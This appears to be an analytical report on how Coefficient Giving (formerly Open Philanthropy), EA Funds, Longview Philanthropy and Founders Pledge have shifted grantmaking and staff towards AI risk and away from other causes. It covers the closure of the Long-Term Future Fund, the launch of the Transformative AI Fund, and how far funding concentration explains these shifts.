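AI may matter more to the decision than that, because the expected money depends on "extremely volatile assets", as the announcement puts it. Smith reported that planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create an estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, so shares in AI companies probably make up a large part of the volatile assets. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the money might never arrive. If it doesn't, the funder will have spent some of its existing money on weaker grants than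 it needed to, although people will still have used the bed nets it funded.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, which suggests how large a change the commitment was for GiveWell.

### The AI researchers

In 2021 Open Philanthropy had one worldview investigations team serving both sides of the organization. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger assigned it to assess the risks of transformative AI and what they meant for current priorities. The team was also to update numbers that the global health staff relied on, such as the dollar value of a year of healthy life. Its researchers worked on both subjects. Davidson, for example, wrote about how to model the speed of an AI take-off, and also studied the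 social benefits of higher productivity, work that Berger counted as cause prioritization for global health.

Most of the well-known people on the AI side have since left. Karnofsky took leave in March 2023 to work on AI safety and left for good in April 2024. In the March 2026 letter, Berger reported that Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith had also left. Cotra had run the technical AI safety grants before turning to forecasts of AI progress, and Carlsmith had written a long report on whether AI systems might seek power. Berger thought it was a good sign that outside organizations such as Forethought and METR could now host such research, but he missed having people who could turn it into a plan for grants. After reading a good theoretical paper on using AI systems to do safety research, for example, a funder still has to work out whom to fund.

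Replacing them was difficult, partly because AI companies were competing for the same people. Some of the people Coefficient Giving tried to recruit thought they could do about as much good working on safety at one of those companies, where they might earn millions of dollars a year. The OpenAI Foundation also hired away Jacob Trefethen, a managing director in Coefficient Giving's global health division, to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease.

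By June 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising senior research posts in its catastrophic-risk division. *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)* describes a research lead who would help decide which sub-fields to back, how fast to spend and where to set the standard for grants. The division expected to make one senior hire for this role and perhaps build a small team around that person. Another post was on a team led by Claire Zabel, which plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. These researchers could have great influence over more than $1 billion a year, but their research questions are all about catastrophic risks.

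For now, funding is growing faster than research. The division has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed is valuable if the technology is moving quickly, but it leaves less time to ask whether the whole category of grants is getting too much money.

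### What the Cause Prioritization Team compares

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was also hiring for its Cause Prioritization Team. *Coefficient Giving is hiring Research Fellows and Strategy Fellows* (Hinthorn, 2026) gave its full name as the Global Health and Wellbeing Cause Prioritization Team, so it does not appear to weigh AI against malaria and factory farming, as the shorter name might suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's *Research Fellow and Strategy Fellow on the Cause Prioritization Team*, it mainly recommends new funds and divides money among the programmes in the Global Health and Wellbeing division. It planned to hire at least three people across three groups, which look for new programmes, make exploratory grants and evaluate the division's results.

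The team's research has led to programmes on lead exposure, air quality, vaccines and drugs for poor countries, aid policy, economic growth, and effective giving and careers. An investigation usually starts with a short study. In late 2025, for example, the team published one on hepatitis D, in which it estimated how much harm the disease does, examined the obstacles to reducing that harm and looked for projects to fund. Only the more promising subjects get a longer study and a comparison with other candidates.

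Lead poisoning shows how slowly Open Philanthropy can take up a new cause. Its staff had been considering the issue since 2019, and in 2021 Rethink Priorities published a report they had commissioned. The staff then did a short investigation of their own, followed by deeper ones on how lead affects health and intelligence. In March 2023 they were about to look for someone to run a programme, but they waited to learn how the review of catastrophic risks and global health would affect their budget. The programme got its own budget six months later. Berger called the delay a mistake. Since then, 12 donors have committed more than $125 million to a joint fund against lead poisoning.

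The team's work is mostly within-cause prioritization, in the terms used for the other organizations here. It compares problems as different as lead paint and slow economic growth, a much wider range than most charity evaluators cover, and some of its leaders have gone on to run large parts of Coefficient Giving. But nearly all of its options are ways to make people healthier or richer. The job description lists neither AI nor animal welfare among the programmes that came out of the team's work. The global health division used to include farm animals, so the team may once have had more say over them.

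No standing team appears to compare the divisions with each other. The staff compared them in a 2022–23 review, made a recommendation to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and expected to revisit the result before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving had not announced a second review by November of that year. Its leaders clearly made large allocation decisions in 2026, but they seem to have had less reason to compare divisions. Berger wrote in March that zero-sum choices between worldviews remained, but with nearly every fund getting a larger budget, he wanted the staff to think less about marginal trade-offs and more about ambitious goals.

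That makes sense while money is plentiful and good staff are scarce. It also postpones the hardest comparison until budgets shrink, when staff will have less time to make it. The fall in assets in 2022 prompted the last such comparison.

### The new name and other donors

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 to mark its work for donors besides Good Ventures. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz always intended the research to be available to any donor with similar principles. When it announced the new name, the organization also turned its programmes into funds open to other donors, and offered advice and tailored lists of grants to anyone wanting to give more than $250,000 a year (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors had contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and the partnerships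 team had grown to ten people.

The change gives Coefficient Giving's staff less control over how much each cause receives. They can't move money given to the lead fund to AI or chicken welfare, for example. Berger had warned in early 2025 that the mix of grants no longer reflected only what the leadership would recommend if it were free to choose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, so their money has probably helped keep the organization working on a broad range of causes.

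The next group of donors may have different interests. Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. Berger replied that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had no idea how much would come. In October 2026, the organization addressed a related conflict of interest by deciding that any shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation.

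Coefficient Giving also advises donors on which causes to choose. In early 2025 this was a small part of its work with them, because nearly all donors already had a good idea of what they wanted to fund, but Berger thought it might eventually become one of the most valuable parts.

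## EA Funds and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

Donors who give too little to qualify for Coefficient Giving's tailored advice can use EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs. In August 2026 EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which could support work on any global catastrophic risk, and opened a fund that supports only work related to AI.

### How EA Funds works

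William MacAskill proposed the funds in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017). A donor who wanted to look beyond GiveWell's recommended charities had to work out which cause mattered most, which interventions worked best within it, and which charities carried them out well and still needed money. Under MacAskill's proposal, donors would choose one or more causes, and fund managers who knew each field would choose the grants. An online questionnaire would help donors who were unsure which cause to choose.

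EA Funds opened as a three-month trial (Vaughan, 2017, *EA Funds beta launch*). It had four funds, for global health and development, animal welfare, the long-run future, and building the effective altruism movement. All the fund managers worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.

Donors choose between causes, and fund managers mostly choose between proposals within a cause. But the staff decide which funds exist, and so which causes donors can choose. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also compared a wider range of proposals than managers of the other funds did, because work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war competed for the same money.

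### The Long-Term Future Fund's record

From 2017, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000 each. It specialized in small projects, although one commenter on MacAskill's proposal had worried that pooled funds would grow too large to bother with them.

The Long-Term Future Fund grew quickly in the early 2020s. A former chair recalled in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the managers made 34 grants in 2020, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 they received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, over a third of everything it ever granted.

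The Long-Term Future Fund officially covered a wide range of risks. According to its page on Manifund, a site where projects raise money, many of its grants dealt with AI, but it also welcomed applications on pandemics, nuclear conflict and long-term institutional reform. One grant in EA Funds' May 2021 round paid $6,917 for a research assistant on a project to apply the lessons of COVID-19 to other global catastrophic risks.

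In practice, AI dominated the fund's grants from early on. A donor who went through the list of grants around the end of 2020 estimated that AI had received about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. The donor wanted the website to make this much clearer. EA Funds' own survey had found that some donors were surprised by the number of AI grants, or disappointed that the fund did not support work on climate change. The staff replied that they received few applications about pandemics, and that playing down pandemics on the website might lead to even fewer.

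A similar exchange took place five years later, when FJehn (2025), in *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything besides AI*, found no recent grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity. FJehn had applied for such a grant and knew others who had, so a lack of applications did not seem to be the reason. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, confirmed that such grants were rare and that biosecurity grants had also become relatively rare. FJehn asked for a notice on the website to save people from writing hopeless applications about nuclear weapons, asteroids or volcanic eruptions. Parikh declined to rule those subjects out because the managers still made a few grants outside the two main areas.

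There is no reliable breakdown of all the money by type of risk. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, the Long-Term Future Fund put more than $20 million into AI risk over five years, well over half its lifetime total. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund was spun out of the Long-Term Future Fund, so some of the managers had already set up a separate fund for AI alone.

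### Why the managers closed it

The closure and the new fund became public on 11 August 2026, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Transformative AI Fund*. Parikh gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) and added that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

The fund closed partly because AI safety had gained other funders. Few others supported the field in 2017, but several had since set up large programmes for technical research, policy, field-building and career changes. The fund's managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders can support the same projects.

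Parikh also found it difficult to make unusual grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants Parikh was most keen on went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to political advocacy. These took a lot of time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre, so Parikh had begun to avoid some ideas. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

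The last reason was about choosing grants well. Parikh thought that AI safety funders most needed to notice important ideas others were missing, and that hiring more people to read applications would not help much. The Long-Term Future Fund had relied mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their week running organizations or doing research. Parikh believed that this kept them in touch with the work, and that full-time grantmakers found it harder to understand a field deeply or change direction quickly.

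EA Funds is nevertheless building the new fund around full-time staff. Its head, Lowe Lundin, led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and co-founded a training organization, so he brings some of the outside experience that Parikh valued, but he will now work on grants full-time. A full-time team should find it easier to answer applicants quickly, though the old managers were not especially slow, with a median response time of 29 days in 2022–23. Parikh, who is advising the new fund, accepted that full-time staff suit a large volume of small grants.

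None of these reasons depends on a finding that AI projects had become better than the alternatives. Parikh mentioned the narrower scope only in a footnote, which acknowledged that the old fund had a broad remit but had come to focus mostly on AI risk. The fund's formally broad remit ended when its managers left for their own reasons.

They also had to decide what to do with about $3.7 million of donors' money. They planned to give about $0.9 million to the new fund and direct the other $2.8 million themselves, partly to existing applicants but mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. On that platform, evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. For example, if a project needs $60,000, a funder giving away $10 million pays $50,000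 and one giving away $2 million pays $10,000.

This arrangement lets the people whom donors originally trusted direct most of the money. But donors who gave with pandemics in mind may be disappointed, since Parikh expected most of the money to go to work on advanced AI. A commenter also worried about conflicts of interest. Lightcone had waived its fees on the old fund's money, but in such a small field many recipients would still be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing the grants.

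### What the new fund leaves out

The Transformative AI Fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with forecasting and field-building that help with either. Lundin expects a small minority of grants to go to other questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI systems can have experiences that matter morally. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and will rarely exceed $300,000. Individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with a new project can apply at any time.

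Biosecurity and nuclear projects now qualify only if they involve AI. A researcher could probably get money to test whether a chatbot helps people make a dangerous virus or to study AI in nuclear command systems, but not to design better masks for the next pandemic or study how to feed people after a nuclear war. The 2021 grant on the lessons of COVID-19 would presumably not qualify now, nor would most projects on institutional reform or supervolcanoes.

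EA Funds says the restriction applies "for now". Lundin justified it by saying that his team saw fewer opportunities in biosecurity and nuclear security and had little expertise in either. The lack of expertise is a good reason for a small new team to be careful, although EA Funds could have looked for a biosecurity specialist when it was hiring. Lundin gave no figures to support the claim about fewer opportunities.

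Since the old managers rarely made such grants, the immediate loss of money is probably small. Applicants have lost more in principle. An exceptional proposal on pandemics could once have beaten that month's AI proposals, but now nobody at EA Funds will consider it. Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its biosecurity spending, but Lundin justifies the new fund by saying that large funders often don't make very small grants. That is as much a problem for somebody who needs $25,000 to try out an idea about pandemics as for somebody with an idea about AI.

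The closure also leaves EA Funds without a fund for donors who care about catastrophic risks in general and want an expert to weigh those risks against each other. Its other three funds cover animal welfare, global health and development, and the infrastructure of effective altruism.

### The case for small, early grants

Lundin forecasts that AI fortunes will soon bring far more money into philanthropy. Donors can only spend that money well if there are organizations able to hire people and run projects, and he thinks AI safety has too few of them. The field has many fellowships and courses, but much less support for people starting organizations.

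Founders are scarce too, but Lundin thinks their number depends partly on how risky it is to start an organization. Someone choosing between a secure job and months of uncertain fundraising may well take the job, and a quick grant of $25,000 could change that decision. New organizations also take time to become ready for large grants, so funders who wait for the new money to arrive will have fewer organizations to fund. Lundin expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to make up for the rest.

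The argument is plausible, but his evidence is thin. He said that many great organizations and people had received their first money from the Long-Term Future Fund, but not how many of those organizations survived or would have started anyway. That record is also an imperfect guide to founding organizations. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a member of the old team asked for donations largely on the grounds that the fund helped independent researchers and people changing careers.

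Lundin also cited the recent surge in Coefficient Giving's funding for GiveWell as a precedent for spending early. The comparison is limited because GiveWell already had programmes that had measured results and could use more money.

EA Ventures, which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran before EA Funds, gives some reason for doubt. It looked for new projects and presented them to donors. Vaughan, who ran it, wrote in the comments on MacAskill's proposal that it closed partly because there were fewer exciting projects than expected, and that donors were also less interested in them than expected. The best projects could often raise money without help. If that is still true, small grants will mostly go to founders who didn't need them or to projects that are unlikely to succeed. But AI safety has grown a lot since 2017, and the 878 applications in the year to March 2023 show that many people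 wanted small grants, though many of them may not have wanted to start an organization.

The gap may also be narrower than Lundin suggested. Lightcone Commons accepts early-stage projects from individuals and companies. It planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, though Lundin was trying to raise much more. That starting amount would pay for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000.

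A good test would follow successful applicants for a few years and compare them with people who narrowly missed out. If the two groups started lasting organizations at similar rates, the grants probably made little difference. Lundin has promised quarterly reports on grants and response times and asked people to judge the fund by them. The first is due before the end of 2026 and does not appear to have come out by early December.

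Outside evaluators have not yet assessed the new fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, the organization's researchers relied on the Long-Term Future Fund for their recommendations after evaluating it in 2023, but they don't think that evaluation applies to a new team with a different remit. They will probably review the new fund in early 2027. They regard the old managers' decision to hand over money instead of granting it themselves as a positive signal. The signal is modest, since those managers were leaving and wanted a fund with open applications to continue.

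### The Animal Welfare Fund

Lundin is modeling the new fund on the Animal Welfare Fund, which grew rapidly as the Long-Term Future Fund approached its end. Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Animal Welfare Fund* that it raised $10 million in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined. Its managers recommended 54 grants worth $5.39 million over about a year, despite a two-month pause while EA Funds left Effective Ventures and merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They want to give away at least $20 million a year.

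Lundin attributed this success mainly to Karolina Sarek, who went from part-time to full-time work on the fund and hired a strong team. By mid-2025, the fund had the equivalent of 3.5 full-time grantmakers, according to *Animal Welfare Fund payout recommendations*. The timing fits his explanation, but donors may also have become more interested in animals, or found Sarek's plans more persuasive than those of other charities. EA Funds is in effect testing the same idea again, though the two cause areas differ so much that the results will be hard to compare.

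The Animal Welfare Fund also has better evidence for small early grants than Lundin gave for AI. It gave $290,000 to start the first dedicated campaigns pressing retailers to improve the treatment of farmed shrimp, and within ten months six large European retailers had made commitments. Retailers can break their promises, as egg buyers sometimes have, but an outsider can check whether they start stunning shrimp before slaughter. A new AI safety organization may take years to produce anything a donor could check so easily.

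The fund also grew without its managers having to choose a single kind of animal. They support work on hens, fish, shrimp, insects and wild animals, and in October 2025 they gave Rethink Priorities $214,678 to fund a leader and a flexible budget for its research on neglected animals.

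## Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge as advisers to donors

Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge mostly advise wealthy people, who make the final decisions, whereas EA Funds pools donations and chooses the grants itself. Longview increased its AI grantmakers from two to ten in less than two years, while Founders Pledge still directs most of its members' money to global health and climate change.

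### What a donor adviser does

A donor adviser researches giving opportunities and recommends them to clients. Longview, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, works mainly with people who give more than $1 million a year. Longview staff teach these donors about a problem, recommend grants and later report on the results, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Founders Pledge serves entrepreneurs and investors, many of whom promise part of their future earnings from selling their companies. It charges no membership fees and relies on donations.

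An adviser's agenda depends on both its own conclusions and its clients' interests. Suppose a client wants to spend $5 million on preventing nuclear war, but the adviser's researchers think AI projects would do more good. They can try to change the client's mind or look for the best nuclear projects. If they refuse to look for nuclear projects, the client may leave and give the money away without advice. If enough clients want nuclear projects, the adviser has a reason to employ nuclear specialists whatever its researchers think of the cause.

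Founders Pledge advised 136 members in 2022, and they followed only 60% of its recommendations, according to its *2022 Impact Report*. In early 2025, Longview Philanthropy began offering recommendations for AI grants to people who could give more than $100,000 a year and already accepted the case for working on AI risk. Its staff promised to match these donors with grants that suited their interests, location and industry.

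### Longview's funds

Longview also runs pooled funds, in which its own staff choose the grants. Three of them show how its work has developed:

| Fund | Opened | Money moved |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | August 2022 (closing in 2026) | over $3.5 million granted |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | no date found | no total found |
| Frontier AI Fund | late 2024 | $20 million raised and $11.1 million granted by September 2025 |

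The Emerging Challenges Fund was the only one of the three meant for small donors. Giving What We Can proposed it, asked Longview to choose the grants, and at first called it the Longtermism Fund. It was intended to suit people who disagreed about which catastrophic risk was worst, so it supported work on several. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced the first round of grants, which gave $70,000 to an AI research centre, $60,000 to the biosecurity group SecureBio, $30,000 to a Rethink Priorities team working on the long-term future and $15,000 to nuclear weapons policy.

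The mix of grants later shifted towards AI. In 2024, Longview Philanthropy reported granting $733,000 to six European groups working on the EU's AI Act, more than half of that year's new grants, and $210,000 for nuclear work. Its summary of the six grants made in 2025 describes all of them in terms of AI. Some also addressed other risks, for example by supporting talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and arms control, or tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

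This record is a poor guide to what an extra donation achieved. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), an assessment for Giving What We Can, pointed out that other funders, including Longview's own clients, would often have paid for the same projects. If a small donor's $1,000 goes to a biosecurity project that a client was about to support, the client has $1,000 more to spend on something else, perhaps AI. A donor who cared about the mix of causes would therefore need to know what Longview's large clients were doing, and most of that is private.

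Longview Philanthropy stopped accepting new donations to its Emerging Challenges Fund in 2026. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention and that Longview is better at advising major donors. That is plausible, since more than 2,000 people gave to the fund over four years and it granted about $3.5 million in total, while the Frontier AI Fund raised nearly six times that amount in nine months.

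The closure came in the same year that EA Funds replaced its own broad catastrophic-risk fund with one for AI. In 2023 Giving What We Can had found no good reason to prefer one fund over the other and planned to split the money in its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. Longview now refers small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which will need new experts to rely on.

Longview Philanthropy reports in *Frontier AI Fund* that the fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, for research, engineering, communications and advocacy on the most advanced AI systems. Only donors considering giving more than $100,000 can see the report on where the money went. Longview keeps such reports private so that it can support riskier or confidential projects. Advocacy groups may well need this discretion, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the grants were any good.

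Longview's interest in AI also extends beyond safety. It runs a private Digital Sentience Fund, and in 2026 it invited proposals on AI and extreme concentration of power, a topic Forethought has studied. Longview's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year.

Donors who prioritize AI don't necessarily want to support all of Longview's AI funds. One commenter on Longview Philanthropy's November 2025 donation appeal endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but was only barely positive about the Digital Sentience Fund. The commenter worried that it would recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious, when the more important question was what kinds of minds should exist in the far future. The fund's manager replied that the goal was to improve the long-term future, and that broader research and field-building were among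 the best ways to achieve it. Another participant argued that society would eventually settle the question politically, so it made sense to build a respected research community first.

### Whether AI displaced nuclear and biological risk

Longview began its nuclear programme in December 2021, as the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder of nuclear security, was winding down its work in the field. MacArthur had provided roughly half of the field's philanthropic money. Its withdrawal made nuclear risk more neglected, and so more attractive to EA funders, who judge causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability.

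Longview soon had trouble funding its nuclear security programme. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* (Kit, 2022) gives the amount the programme's leaders expected to grant at first as up to $10 million. In December 2022, Kit added a note that the amount was now undecided because Longview was looking for new funders. The FTX Future Fund, which had given Longview $15 million by July 2022 (EA Forum, *Longview Philanthropy*), had collapsed a month earlier, so its collapse and Longview's search for funders were probably connected.

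Longview's nuclear programme survived and grew, from two grantmakers earlier in 2025 to four by that November. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* reports more than 50 grants so far. They pay for research, unofficial talks between experts from rival powers, and training for people who may later work in government. Longview and Founders Pledge also helped found the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, in which several funders pool money. Its first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The members considered more than $68 million in proposals promising and funded 12 projects for $5.4 million.

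Longview's AI programme has grown much faster than its nuclear one. It had two AI grantmakers in early 2025 and six by November. Longview's *About* page now lists ten people on the AI programme and still four on the nuclear one. In mid-2026 Longview advertised for up to three more specialists in American AI policy. It directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects in 2025 but did not break the total down by field.

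AI work seems to have grown alongside nuclear work, at least in staff. Some of the nuclear work has also moved closer to AI. Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund emphasizes the overlap, such as the use of AI to choose military targets. The overlap is relevant to nuclear specialists because AI could change how quickly leaders must decide whether to launch. Longview also still funds research on what could replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026.

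Biosecurity has fared worse. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* still lists it as one of three areas, but no grantmaker on the staff page specializes in it, and Longview's 2026 job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* described the organization's grantmaking as covering only AI and nuclear weapons policy. AI may not have pushed biosecurity out, because Longview may never have had a specialist biosecurity team. In 2022 it was hiring one person to cover all the existential risks outside its nuclear programme. But the Emerging Challenges Fund was the only fund whose stated purpose included engineered pathogens, and Longview has no biosecurity fund to replace it.

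### Founders Pledge's portfolio

Founders Pledge did not turn to AI in the same way. In 2022 its members made 616 grants in 37 cause areas, worth $67 million. About $26 million of this went to charities and funds that its researchers recommended. The 2022 report does not split that money by cause, but it does give separate figures for several pooled funds. They can be set beside the figures for 2025:

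| Cause | Granted by its funds, 2022 | Granted by its funds, 2025 | Contributions reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $0.7 million | about $14 million | $124.9 million |
| Climate | $2.3 million | $38.8 million | $55 million (fund only) |
| Global catastrophic risks | new fund opened | $1.7 million | $10.8 million |
| Animal welfare | $0.3 million | no figure found | no figure found |

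The 2025 figures come mostly from Founders Pledge's *Improving global health and development*, *Reducing climate damage* and *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. The figures in the last column are not fully comparable, because those for health and catastrophic risks include gifts that members made directly to recommended charities. Health received about 65% of the contributions in the table, climate 29% and catastrophic risks 6%. AI is only part of the catastrophic-risk programme, so its share must be smaller than 6%.

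Contributions to work on catastrophic risk grew fastest, rising 277% in a year from less than $3 million. Contributions to global health rose by 36%, but the increase in dollars was about four times as large.

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund publishes the amount of every grant, so its spending on AI is easier to measure. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* on the fund lists ten recipients. Seven received a total of $990,000 for work largely on AI, including $250,000 for talks on AI governance between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The other three received $690,000 for work mainly on nuclear weapons. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started. By this count, nearly 60% of the money went to AI, but the fund still had about $7.5 million to spend in December 2025, so that share could soon change considerably.

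The division of research staff by field is harder to establish. In December 2025, Founders Pledge's *Meet the team* listed separate research leads for climate, global health, catastrophic risk and emerging areas, but none for AI. Several researchers' titles did not name a field, and the 2022 report has no staff breakdown for comparison.

The catastrophic-risk team has since changed. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* now lists three staff: an applied researcher who came from work on AI risk, a research assistant, and Matt Lerner, who has led all the organization's research since 2021. The previous programme lead is no longer listed, and the researcher behind much of the nuclear work stopped co-leading the fund during 2026. The programme has portfolios for AI safety and governance, great-power conflict, biosecurity and experimental ideas, and its introduction describes the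 transition to powerful AI as especially important. A gradual move towards AI is quite possible within this small programme.

### Why Founders Pledge stayed broad

Founders Pledge recruits company owners regardless of which problems they care about. A job advertisement on the careers site Escape the City mentions members from Airbnb, Spotify and Uber, and describes research on the long-term future, people alive today and animals. Advisers help members work out their values before recommending anything. A member who wants to pay for vaccines can stay for years without taking an interest in AI, and Founders Pledge would lose that member's vaccine donations if it covered only AI.

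Longview chose a narrower focus before it took on clients. Its published principles count future generations equally with people alive today and name future generations as the focus of its work. Even in 2018, a donor interested only in malaria would have had little reason to approach Longview. Its work has therefore become more concentrated within catastrophic risk, whereas 80,000 Hours largely gave up global health and animal welfare.

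The way Founders Pledge collects money also protects its smaller and older programmes. Donors give to the Climate Fund to reduce climate damage, so staff can't use that money for AI, however promising AI projects look. In global health, about $100 million of the $124.9 million went directly to recommended charities instead of through the two pooled funds.

Events in 2025 also increased the demand for other causes. When the US government froze foreign aid in January, Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, another charity that promotes effective giving, opened an emergency fund and raised more than $13 million in six months. Founders Pledge's climate team expected to grant at least $40 million in 2026, and the organization plans to roughly triple its giving to cost-effective projects "across all cause areas" over five years.

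An organization with these members would probably have a broad portfolio whatever its researchers believed, so none of this shows that Founders Pledge's researchers compared AI with health and climate and judged a 6% share for all catastrophic risks to be right. The researchers do seem to have gained some influence over where the money goes, since the share of members' grants going to recommended projects rose from about 39% in 2022 to between 54% and 66% in 2025, depending on which figures in Founders Pledge's *Funding high-impact global change* one uses.

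### How each decides the split between causes

Founders Pledge's members mostly decide where the money goes, one gift at a time. The researchers influence those decisions by choosing which causes to investigate and which charities to recommend, and they publish long reports on how to spend money within a cause. In November 2025, for example, the climate team published an analysis of how donors should spread their grants across regions whose politics might turn against climate policy. Founders Pledge may not calculate how much climate should get compared with AI, because nobody there controls enough of the money to act on the result.

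Longview has more control over its agenda and publishes the general test it uses to choose fields, a version of the usual three-part one. The test doesn't cover how much money or staff each field should get, or why AI now has ten people and nuclear weapons four. Longview recommends a grant to clients when at least two staff members consider it exceptional.

Longview compared individual grants informally when Townsend examined its process in 2023. Its staff roughly ranked the available options and funded the best ones, without a common measure of benefit or a fixed standard that a grant had to meet. Townsend was persuaded that this might be right for Longview, because a formal system takes time to maintain and the staff handled few enough grants to keep track of them all. But Townsend saw the full reasoning behind only some of the grants, and worked for the organization that had started the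 fund. The evaluation was also brief, since Giving What We Can's evaluations that year took an average of about one working week from each of two researchers.

Longview told Townsend that it would consider changing its method if it began making many more grants, and its staff and spending have since grown substantially. The 2026 job advertisement asks for people who can estimate a grant's cost-effectiveness, so the AI team may now rely more on quantitative estimates. Those estimates would help it choose between two AI policy groups. Longview would also need a shared estimate of how likely each catastrophe is, and how much a grant can reduce the danger, to compare either group with a dialogue on nuclear weapons.

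## How far concentrated funding explains the shifts

Founders Pledge and Longview answer to many clients, but most of the other organizations had one dominant funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied most of the money in effective altruism after FTX collapsed, and was spending much more on AI in the same years that its grantees turned to AI.

One hypothesis is that when a single funder supplies most of a field's money, its interests shape what everyone else in the field studies, even if the funder never asks a grantee to change course.

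### How a funder could steer research

Funders can change what an organization studies most directly through restricted grants, which the recipient may spend only on a named project or cause. If a funder pays for AI policy research but not for comparisons between causes, a research organization will hire AI policy researchers. Hiring should then follow restricted grants, and a team should shrink when the funder stops paying for it.

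Expected grants can influence an organization even if all its money is unrestricted. Its director knows what the funder cares about and plans next year's work with the renewal in mind. The organization's work should then shift before the money arrives, and the shift should be largest at organizations that depend most on one donor. This kind of influence would leave very little written evidence.

A funder also affects which projects get founded. If people with an idea for an AI safety organization can raise money in a month, and people who want to compare causes can't raise any, the field will move towards AI without any existing organization changing its priorities. One would expect many new AI organizations alongside older ones that carry on much as before.

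The funder's staff and the grantees' staff read the same arguments about AI, and many of them know each other, so they may have reached the same conclusion at about the same time without the funding causing it.

### How much the organizations depended on it

A forum user's tally of EA giving in 2023 lists $691 million from Open Philanthropy, or 89% of the total. Another $33 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $54 million came from everyone else. The tally leaves out GiveWell's $318 million because many of GiveWell's donors don't think of themselves as effective altruists. Including it lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, though some of GiveWell's money came from Open Philanthropy.

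Neither figure is quite the right one for testing the hypothesis. Much of the $691 million went to health programmes, and a research organization cares about its own share of the much smaller amount available for research and advice. No one seems to have published a figure for that.

Some organizations publish enough to estimate how much they depend on their largest funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* says that it had received about £45 million by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The next largest donor, who is anonymous, had given between £1 million and £2 million. Coefficient Giving's share was therefore at least 44%, and probably higher. Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours totaling $39.4 million, which is about £31 million at $1.27 to the pound, or roughly two-thirds of the £45 million.

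Rethink Priorities' dependence on Open Philanthropy is harder to measure. Peter Wildeford put Open Philanthropy's share of the budget at 48% around 2020. Rethink Priorities (2023) called Open Philanthropy its largest funder and said it wanted to raise more from others, but gave no percentage.

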